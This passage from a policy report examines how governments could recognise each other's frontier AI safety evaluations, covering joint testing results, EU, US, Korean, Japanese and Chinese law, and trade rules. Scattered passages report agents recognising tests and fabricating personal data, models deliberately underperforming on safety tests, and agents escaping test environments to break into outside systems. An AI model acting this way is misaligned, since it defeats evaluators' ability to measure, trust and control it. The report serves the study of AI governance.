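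The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so some of the differences between languages could be due to chance. The testers would have needed about 2,400 tasks per language to reduce the margin to two points.

AI graders did worse here than with conversations. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23% for one grader and 28% for the other. The graders were usually too lenient, for instance classifying a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless.

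For the cybersecurity tests, the United Kingdom, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two other models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The models, running as agents, attempted each task ten times. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, so a single attempt at each task would have been a poor measure of its ability.

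A model's score also depends heavily on how the laboratory counts repeated attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, a laboratory that reports the average will get about 30%. A laboratory that counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds will have a 97% chance of recording a success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a regulator who compared them without knowing the method would think they came from two very different models.

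Some of the tasks were faulty. In one, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

Changing the prompt or doubling the amount of text the agents could process made little difference. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered for one of the two models. That model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the list of key findings, and the British summary repeats the latter. A laboratory that relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model, so institutes have good reason to exchange logs as well as conclusions.

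The exercise is weaker evidence on whether laboratories agree, because the three institutes started from a common set-up and then each varied different settings. Their main statistical analysis also did not estimate how much the results depended on which institute ran the test.

### Shared guidance for the simpler tests

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), and invited comments until 31 March. In July the Network issued its own guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which builds on the NIST draft and gives outside evaluators more detail, particularly on elicitation.

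In February, NIST (2026) wrote that the Network's emerging consensus reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft. The American draft thus became a basis for guidance shared by ten members, including the EU, although both documents are voluntary.

The Network's guidance addresses many of the problems found in the exercises. It says evaluators should mark all models in the same way, though each model may need different prompts to perform at its best. Evaluators should tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, because a prompt may happen to suit the questions it was tuned on. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators should also check AI graders against human judgement, repeat each task, keep full logs and report how uncertain the result is. The guidance sets no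 limit on how far two laboratories' results may differ before a regulator should distrust them.

It covers only automated tests, in which a program or another model marks the answers, and mainly those that measure capabilities. It leaves out:

- safeguard tests, in which testers try to get round a model's protections;
- agent tests, although much of the advice applies to them as well;
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
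- human uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have, for example, only a search engine;
- the interpretation of results.

These gaps are serious for anyone concerned with severe risks. Two institutes might agree that a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly but still have no shared way to decide whether it would help a novice make a pathogen. An uplift study would come closer to answering that, but it would be harder for a second laboratory to reproduce because it relies on human volunteers, who differ in skill and motivation. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers advice on such studies, and the Network refers evaluators to it.

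European rules demand more. Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, it also requires companies to use the best available elicitation methods and match the abilities of likely misusers (*Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Companies must also engage qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025).

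| What Appendix 3 demands | What the Network's guidance offers |
| --- | --- |
| Internal validity (the score reflects the ability in question, not a flaw in the test) | Check AI graders against people, read transcripts, look for faulty tasks |
| External validity (the result holds outside the test) | Make the prompts and conditions resemble real use |
| Reproducibility (others can get the same result) | Record the model version, host, code and settings |
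| Elicitation that matches likely misusers | Experiment with prompts and settings, but look elsewhere for how to set up agents |
| As little deception by the model as possible | Report any sign that the model recognised the test |
| Qualified outside evaluators with adequate access | Practical advice for these evaluators, but no minimum level of access |

The Code thus sets aims for all kinds of evaluation, while the Network has agreed on methods for only one. Some of the Code's aims are still vague. In June 2026 the AI Office was still asking experts what should qualify an outside evaluator, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026). Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed four aims for European evaluations, including the Code's three. The Code leaves out the fourth, portability, which broadly means that other people can run the test elsewhere and would probably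 matter most to a foreign regulator.

### Why models are harder to measure than chemicals

Test results depend partly on how well a laboratory elicits a model's capabilities. The nine-point gap on the pilot's reading test came from prompts alone. Frontier developers also have tools, computing power and knowledge of their own models that a government laboratory may lack. The Code requires laboratories to use the best available methods, but those methods improve quickly, so two laboratories that tested a model six months apart could both comply and get different results.

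The pilot teams suggested reporting a range of scores from different approaches instead of a single number. A regulator should usually pay most attention to the top of that range. If one laboratory gets a model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt. A government could therefore accept a foreign finding of danger on less evidence than a foreign finding of safety. It would still need the transcripts to check for cheating, since models sometimes score highly by, for example, finding the answers online.

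A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data, and saturated if good models all score near the top. The institutes already considered the pilot's maths and reading tests saturated in 2024. Three laboratories that all report about 95% may agree only because the test is too easy. The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the questions private, but then other laboratories cannot inspect them. The only remedy for saturation is to write harder questions.

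In the 2025 agent exercise, reviewers found at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation. One agent created false personal data for a social security application while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly". The 2026 International AI Safety Report cited evidence that some models deliberately underperform in safety tests, according to the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

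Repeating the test in another country does not help if the model recognises it there too, because both laboratories will get the same misleading score. The Network recommends using more realistic tasks, reading transcripts and reporting any signs that the model recognised the test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the Network's guidance treats measuring such hidden awareness as an open research question. Access to the model's internal workings might help, and the Code already provides for giving outside evaluators some access.

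**Changes after testing.** Unlike a chemical, a model that runs on a company's servers may change between two tests. The company can update it, or a hosting provider can run a compressed version that needs less computing power and performs worse. According to the Network's guidance, such changes are hard to detect from overall scores. The guidance recommends recording the exact version and provider, and checking a few results against published ones before starting the full evaluation.

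Most of the models in the joint exercises had openly released weights, so each institute could run the same files. With a closed model, a foreign institute has to rely on the developer's assurance that it is testing the same version as the first institute. An agreement between governments could require developers to keep each tested version available for a fixed period and to announce changes that might affect the results.

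People usually use a model as part of a system that includes instructions, tools and filters, and the system's abilities depend on all of them. When testers in the agent exercise took away the Python tool on Intercode, one model used about 13 times as much text and the other about 120 times, as the agents looked for ways to work without it. A test of a model with one set of tools may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model performs with another.

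At a meeting in December 2025, Network members agreed that evaluators should test whole systems but did not agree on how (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). The European Commission has put out a tender that includes work on evaluating agents, and describes its own regulatory thinking about them as preliminary. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft from NIST, proposes a four-stage method for designing a test to suit each organisation's needs. That would be useful to a hospital choosing software, but it could make it harder for countries to accept each other's results, because two countries that each designed their own test would have less to compare. Testing every model with one standard set of tools, then adding tests of particular products, would be better for recognition between countries.

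### Tests that nobody can publish

To repeat a test, a second laboratory needs the questions, the prompts, the marking scheme and ideally the transcripts. In biology and cybersecurity, some of this material is dangerous. A good answer to a question about growing a pathogen could help somebody grow one, and a hacking test may contain a working attack. Publishing the material would also contaminate the test, because later models could be trained on it. UK AISI argues that state evaluators are uniquely able to use national security information in their tests. However, the more of this information they use, the less of their work they can show to anyone else. Network members have not agreed on what evaluators should share.

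A common report format, such as the one promised in the Paris Declaration, would be the easiest step. Network members agree that templates help, but not on how flexible they should be. A report could state the purpose of the test, the model version, the elicitation methods, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the uncertainty of the result, without revealing the test questions. A regulator could then tell whether a laboratory had given the model only one attempt or left its safeguards on, but not whether the questions were any good.

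Another option is for one institution to keep a set of test questions secret and use it to test models for everybody. NIST launched such a programme in July 2026. Developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, and NIST uses the same data, metrics and scoring for every model (NIST, 2026). The first tasks involve image analysis, so the programme has not yet shown that the approach works for testing dangerous capabilities.

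Two countries could also each keep their own sealed biology test and compare the tests by running both on the same openly released models. If the tests ranked those models in the same order, each government would have some reason to trust the other's result for a closed model. The main weakness is that questions to a closed model normally pass through the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Governments would need either a binding promise from the developer not to keep or train on the questions, or a secure copy of the model to test in isolation.

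Finally, experts from several countries could test a model together in one place. Visitors could read the questions, suggest prompts and watch the marking, then take home a signed report but none of the sensitive material. The FDA's experts learned to trust European drug inspectors in a similar way, by watching them at work. The Network did something close to this in the cybersecurity part of its second exercise, when France supplied an internal benchmark and Britain ran about 130,000 test samples for the group.

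Joint testing would suit allies that already share secrets, but it needs many people with both security clearance and specialist knowledge. Several small countries could send one shared expert, but each would have to rely on that person's account of a test its own officials had not seen.

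## How can one country's law give effect to compliance shown in another?

A state can write its laws so that compliance shown abroad counts at home, even without a treaty. Several AI laws do this, but for frontier models the provisions mostly help a developer reuse its own documents. The EU, California and South Korea do not require their authorities to accept another government's finding that a frontier model is safe enough.

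### The legal devices

The simplest way is for the law to cite a standard. If a Korean law required developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001, a Californian company that already followed it would have little to change, though Korean officials would still check its compliance themselves. A presumption of conformity goes further by shifting the burden of proof to those officials.

Legislators often write equivalence into law as "deemed compliance", so that a company that meets one law counts as meeting another. A state can also designate foreign assessors, for example by letting a laboratory in Osaka issue a certificate that European law requires. The EU and the United States tried this for several products in a 1998 agreement. A regulator can also rely on another regulator's finding, as EASA did with American aircraft.

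A government can do any of these on its own. It has to negotiate only if it wants other countries to treat its companies the same way, or if its law requires an agreement, as EU law does for foreign assessors.

### Europe's route for foreign assessors

Under the EU's AI Act, an assessment body from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do the work of a notified body if it meets the same requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Article 39* text. Recital 127, part of the act's explanatory preamble, ties this to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to *Article 39*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under the recital, as reproduced by the legal database Springlex, the Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

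This route does not cover frontier models because notified bodies assess AI systems for high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which predates this year's amendments, makers of biometric systems must use a notified body if they have not fully applied a harmonised standard. Most other providers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, assess themselves. AI in products such as medical devices follows the usual procedure for those products. None of these procedures covers general-purpose models.

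If the EU and Japan concluded an agreement under Article 39, a Japanese laboratory could certify a face recognition system built on a frontier model, but not the model itself. The EU does not issue certificates for frontier models, so Japan would have no European certificate to recognise in return. Instead, the AI Office supervises these models directly for all 27 member states.

The European Commission's *Article 92* text allows the AI Office to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets the rules for these evaluations. It allows the Commission to demand access to a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and anything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the evaluation, which helps keep sealed test questions from the developer.

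The regulation's criteria for independence do not include nationality, so an American or Japanese expert could presumably qualify. But the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI would therefore count against it, and most other evaluators who know frontier models well would have the same problem.

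Article 92 also leaves some room for foreign test results. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it has gathered from the developer is insufficient. If a developer submits a thorough report from, say, the British institute, the AI Office may decide that it has enough. This is the closest EU law comes to relying on a foreign finding about a frontier model, but the decision is entirely up to the AI Office. The Office can also investigate systemic risks even if the developer's information is sufficient.

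### What signing the Code of Practice does

Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Until a harmonised standard exists, they may rely on a code of practice to show compliance. Once one exists, any developer that followed it would have a presumption of conformity under *Article 40*. Neither EN 18286 nor ISO/IEC 42001 has this effect for frontier models, because the first covers only high-risk systems and the second is not a harmonised standard.

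The Commission found on 1 August 2025 that the Code adequately covers the duties in Article 55 and in Article 53, which applies to all general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the Code is still non-binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards. Its *General FAQ* on the Code sets out how the AI Office treats companies that sign and those that don't.

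| | Follows a harmonised standard | Signs and follows the Code | Does neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal position | The authority presumes compliance with the duties the standard covers | The developer may use the Code to demonstrate compliance | The developer must show that its own measures are adequate |
| What the AI Office looks at | Whether the developer follows the standard | Whether the developer adheres to the Code | The measures themselves, and probably more requests for information and access |
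| Available for frontier models | Not yet | Yes | Yes |

A company may withdraw its signature at any time, and it can also sign only in part. xAI, for example, must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, according to a copy of the European Commission's signatory list (2025).

The Commission expects companies that refuse to sign the Code to explain how their measures meet the law, for instance through a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. Meta may therefore have to describe its practices in the Code's terms even if it rejects the Code.

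This option is also the easiest way to use foreign compliance in the EU. A Chinese developer that had followed a Chinese safety standard could submit the evidence as an alternative means of compliance, and the Commission would assess it. This resembles equivalence, but the Commission judges each company's evidence separately, so another Chinese developer could not rely on that decision alone.

Foreign practice could also influence the Code itself. Article 56 of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage codes that take account of "international approaches". The Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. If the review added the Network's guidance on automated evaluations, a developer that had followed the guidance in Singapore could use the same work in the EU. The Commission may also give a code general validity across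 the EU through an implementing act, which is binding law and would give the text a firmer legal basis than signatures do.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

Before August 2026, the European Commission had to negotiate for access to models. In May, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (Landauro, 2026) reported that OpenAI had offered access, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information and access, require safeguards, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal compliance dialogues and keep its formal powers in reserve.

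The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

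Two incidents from the summer then tested how far the AI Act reaches. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

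Lawyers told the press that the AI Act's exemption for research, which covers work on models before they go on the market, applies to such testing. However, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development", which suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore everything before release. If the lawyers are right, an accident in a Californian laboratory could affect a European company without creating any duty under the act to report it.

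The Commission asked for more details in November, including how many incidents had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from The Future Society and other groups, who want the Commission to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. The Commission had presumably not yet taken those steps. The groups also point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

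The AI Office has good reason to use other countries' tests where it can, because it may not have the staff to check very much itself. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, according to the bill digest published by Plural Policy. Under this disclosure duty, a developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 gets no presumption of conformity, and one that follows no international standard could apparently comply by saying so.

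SB 53's fines give the duty more force. If a developer writes that it tests every model by the methods in the EU's Code and then skips the tests for one release, California's attorney general could seek a fine for the broken promise. A foreign standard can therefore become enforceable in California without the state deciding to recognise it. The weakness is that the developer chooses what to promise and can amend the framework later.

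SB 53 uses deemed compliance in one area, incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on the subject if its requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the designated federal rules, and California treats it as complying with the state duty to report. If the developer breaks those federal rules, it also violates SB 53.

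The provision covers only incident reports and only federal rules, so a report to the EU's AI Office doesn't count. But it would be a good model for wider recognition, because it includes a test for equivalence and a penalty for relying on the other rules without following them. The US Constitution bars California from making a treaty with the EU, but the state could probably accept European reports by amending its own statute. A court might object if it thought California was conducting foreign policy.

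New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer can use much the same framework in both states, which saves work, but New York requires it to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A report filed in California does not satisfy the duty to report in New York.

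Federal law could pre-empt, or override, both statutes. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft federal legislation to replace many of them. His executive order can't repeal a state law, so California and New York can enforce theirs until an act of Congress or a court ruling overrides them. In November 2026, the federal government's scheme was still voluntary. According to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026), developers may submit a model to a body within NIST for a 30-day review before release, but the executive order behind the scheme rules out mandatory licensing. A favourable review doesn't exempt a developer from SB 53.

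A federal law could make recognition easier, since other countries would have one set of American rules to assess instead of several. But if it removed the state duties and put nothing comparable in their place, it could make recognition harder, because foreign regulators would have only voluntary commitments to rely on.

### South Korea, Japan and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and report to the science ministry on how they have done so. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations that also meet further criteria. Large foreign companies without an office in Korea must appoint a local representative to deal with the ministry.

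South Korea's AI Basic Act has a form of deemed compliance for high-impact AI, such as software used in healthcare. A company that has taken equivalent measures under other Korean laws is treated as having taken those the act requires. This avoids duplication, but compliance with the EU's AI Act does not count. The act's separate duties for the largest models have no such provision.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 requires much less. It has no fines or compulsory certificate and relies on businesses to cooperate with the government, which must write guidelines in line with international norms. A developer can therefore offer whatever safety documents it already has, but Japanese officials have no formal way to recognise them because the law doesn't require any.

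Australia has not yet decided whether its law will recognise compliance shown abroad. Mills reported in November that parliament had not passed the proposed AI standards legislation, which would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluations and notify the government quickly of incidents. For a foreign developer, much would depend on who qualifies as an independent evaluator. If Australia insisted on its own list of evaluators, METR might have to repeat for the Australian government an evaluation it had just done in San Francisco. If Australia accepted any evaluator that met common criteria, one evaluation could be used in both places.

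### Does trade law require recognition?

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade binds almost every government mentioned here, and it encourages most of these devices. Article 2.4 requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Under Article 2.7, they are to give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' regulations as equivalent. Under Article 6, they must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives the same assurance as their own. They may first consult the other country about whether its assessors are competent.

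Article 2.4 has the most force. In 2002 the EU lost a case to Peru because it reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while the international food standard also allowed the name, with a qualifier, for the Peruvian species. A government that ignored a suitable international standard when writing AI rules could face a similar complaint.

But a document written by several governments does not necessarily count as an international standard. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a definition of "dolphin-safe" as an international standard because it came from an organisation that countries could join only by invitation. The standard has to come from a body open to all WTO members. ISO and IEC probably meet this condition, but the Network, with its ten members, probably does not, so a country could ignore its evaluation guidance without breaching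 Article 2.4. A government could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is ineffective for preventing catastrophes because each company chooses its own limits.

A more basic difficulty is that the agreement covers products and excludes services. Most customers use frontier models over the internet, without receiving a copy, which looks much more like a service. The position depends on how the model reaches the customer:

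- A robot or medical device with a model inside is a product, so the agreement applies to technical rules for it.
- Access to a model on the developer's servers is most likely a service, so the agreement does not apply.
- Model weights that a customer downloads could be either, because WTO members have never settled how to classify digital products.

Even for downloaded weights, a law such as SB 53 may fall outside the agreement because the law mainly regulates what developers publish and report, whereas a technical regulation sets out a product's characteristics or how to make it.

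Services come under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. It allows but doesn't require a country to recognise another's licences and certificates. A country that does so must give other members a fair chance to show that theirs deserve the same treatment. If the EU accepted only Japanese evaluators, China could therefore ask it to recognise Chinese ones too. Both WTO agreements also allow exceptions for national security, which governments would surely invoke for tests involving weapons or cyberattacks.

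Trade law is therefore unlikely to force any country to accept a foreign evaluation of a frontier model. It does give governments a reason to start from ISO standards and questions to ask about foreign assessors. It also gives a developer's home government an argument in negotiations.

### One model in three jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, which has signed the Code, trains a new model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in California, the EU and South Korea. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's threshold is 10²⁶. If the model also meets Korea's further criteria, all three sets of rules apply. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have triggered only the European duties on systemic risk. The developer's location doesn't exempt it from the EU's rules, which apply to providers "located within the Union or in a third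 country", as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains.

The developer tests the model once, with help from an outside evaluator, and uses the results everywhere. It sends its framework and a detailed model report to the AI Office. In California it publishes the framework and a shorter transparency report, and regularly sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The developer's representative in Korea reports to the science ministry on how it has managed the risks.

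The developer can't reuse its conclusions so easily, because the laws define the danger differently. California's law covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes at least a billion dollars in damage. The EU's systemic risks also include large-scale effects on fundamental rights, and the Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. A test result that matters under the EU's rules might therefore be irrelevant under California's.

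Two months later, an agent running on the model breaks into a company's network in Lyon, but nobody is hurt. Under the Code, the developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring may also count. The developer may therefore have to report the incident to the AI Office but not to its own state government.

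| Document | What the developer can reuse | What it must redo | Who else may see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Most of the text | Sections on risks that only one law covers | Anyone can read the version published in California, which may omit trade secrets and security details |
| Test results | The data, if the model version is the same | Any extra tests that one authority demands | California requires a public summary; the AI Office must keep the confidential details secret |
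| Outside evaluator's report | The report, as evidence | The case that the evaluator meets each authority's requirements | Depends on the contract between developer and evaluator |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The certificate, as evidence of good management | The explanation of which legal duties it supports | Anyone, if the company publishes it |
| Model report for the EU | The description of the model and its safeguards | The judgement of risk under each law | Foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement with the EU |
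| Summary of internal-use risks for California | The underlying analysis | The format and timing | California exempts it from public records requests |
| Incident report | The facts | The legal classification, deadline and form | The AI Office needs a confidentiality arrangement to share it abroad; California may share its reports with federal and state bodies, but SB 53 does not list foreign governments |

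The last column shows a bigger obstacle to recognition than the differences between the forms. The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services could each hold part of the evidence about the same model and have no legal way to compare it. The developer may send its own documents to both, but from those copies alone, neither regulator can be sure it has received the same version as the other.

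When two companies plan a merger that several countries must approve, they often sign waivers that let the competition authorities discuss their confidential files with each other. A frontier developer could sign similar waivers for its evaluation results and incident reports, and governments would not have to change their laws to allow it. A developer that refused would at least have to explain why it was willing to give two regulators the same information but not to let them discuss it.

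## Can recognition work between rivals and without a treaty?

Rivals can recognise some of each other's safety work without a treaty, provided each can check the claims it relies on and would lose something if caught cheating. Under the CB scheme, for example, an American certification body can already use a Chinese laboratory's test report on a kettle. Recognition is harder for frontier AI because a government may gain more from hiding what a model can do than from having its tests accepted abroad, and its security services may treat the test results as secret.

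### When cheating pays

A simple model of repeated dealings shows what honesty depends on. Suppose recognition is worth *b* a year to each country, mainly in tests it no longer has to repeat. A country that cheats, for instance by certifying a model it knows to be dangerous, gains an extra *g* each year until the other side finds out. That happens with probability *p* in any year and ends recognition for good. If δ is the value the country puts on next year relative to this one, honesty pays as long as

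*g* / *b* ≤ δ*p* / (1 − δ)

A country that values next year at 90% of this year and has a 50% chance of being caught will stay honest unless cheating is worth more than 4.5 times as much as recognition. If the chance of being caught falls to 5%, the limit drops to 0.45 times. Impatience also lowers the limit. A government that expects the next year or two to decide who leads in AI might value next year at only half of this one, and its limit would be 0.5 times even with a 50% chance of being caught.

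The numbers are illustrative, but they may help explain why governments comply with the chemicals system. A government gains little from letting its laboratories falsify tests on fish, foreign inspectors return regularly, and everyone expects to still be trading chemicals in twenty years. In frontier AI, the gain from cheating could be large, fraud could be hard to detect, and the time horizon could be short.

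Rivalry also affects which findings deserve belief. A government is more credible when it reports danger in its own country's model, which it has reason to keep quiet about, than when it reports danger in a competitor's, since it may be promoting its own industry. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US commerce secretary presented the report as evidence of American dominance. The result may well be right, and a Chinese laboratory could check it by repeating the test on DeepSeek's published weights.

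Refusals look political too. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the EU or the United States did, and its airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, two years after Europe cleared it. Outsiders could not tell how much of the delay was due to safety concerns and how much to the trade dispute.

Secrecy limits what either side can check. A report that a model can break into a certain kind of system warns defenders, but an intelligence service can also learn from it which systems are vulnerable and what the other country's hackers may soon be able to do. Rivals can still exchange some information. In April 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was gathering information from its members about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Mythos model to share with regulators and central banks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s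 Mythos* (2026). China belongs to the FSB, so Western officials would presumably contribute only what they were willing to let Beijing read. That information might be enough for regulators to tell banks to patch their systems faster, but they would need much more to verify a test.

### China's rules and red lines

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* sets out the official view of AI risk. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published it in September 2024, and version 2.0 followed a year later. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology, such as flawed training data, from risks that arise in use and from wider effects on society. The risks it lists include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control, which Western frameworks also cover. Version 2.0 grades risk by how capable an AI system is, where people use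 it and how widely. The framework is guidance and does not set a test score at which a developer must stop.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much closer to the Western company frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It proposes two thresholds for each severe risk. Crossing a "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a "red line" means suspending development, deployment or both. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, the assessor considers the setting in which it would operate, who or what might cause harm, and whether the model has the necessary capabilities.

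In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published test results for Chinese and Western models. None had crossed a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

China's most precise thresholds instead cover the 31 risks listed in TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), which providers have used to assess their chatbots before registering them with the authorities. The risks include discrimination and breaches of privacy, but also content that violates "core socialist values".

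| Text | Risks covered | Threshold | Who sets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Basic Security Requirements* | 31 risks, mostly in a chatbot's content | At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers acceptable; at least 95% refusals on questions it must not answer | A state standards committee |
| *AI Safety Governance Framework* 2.0 | Technical, practical and social risks, including weapons and loss of control | Grades of risk, with no fixed score | Left to later standards and regulators |
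| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* | Misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks | Yellow and red lines | Proposed by the two research bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Measurable tiers | Each developer |

The lists overlap most on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, where Chinese and Western regulators could at least compare test results. They would have little use for each other's findings on political content. If a chatbot were certified as refusing 95% of forbidden questions, a European official might conclude that it suppresses lawful speech.

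China's national standard for AI management systems, GB/T 45081-2024, is identical to ISO/IEC 42001, which is also used in the West. China's accreditation body belonged to both of the international associations that merged in 2026. China has taken part in the ISO and IEC committee on AI from the start and hosted its first meeting, in Beijing in 2018. In July 2025 the Chinese government published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which calls for a widely recognised safety framework, a system for testing AI risks, and standards work through ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. A shared test system would be a step towards mutual recognition, but the plan does not specify whose laboratories' results would be accepted or who would inspect those laboratories.

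### What Washington and Beijing agreed

China and the US agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also announced that Trump and Xi would use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

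Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), by Voice of America, found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Presidents Biden and Xi made a firmer promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, because both governments put it in their written accounts.

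Neither meeting led to agreement on test methods, thresholds or the acceptance of results. The incident channel comes closest to recognition, but it will depend on each side answering the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An AI incident could be just as embarrassing and might spread within hours.

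### Three places to agree on standards

Governments could also write standards in smaller or larger groups. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three such groups and rates each on responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise a standard), legitimacy and expertise.

| Circle | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
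| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like-minded states that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO and IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

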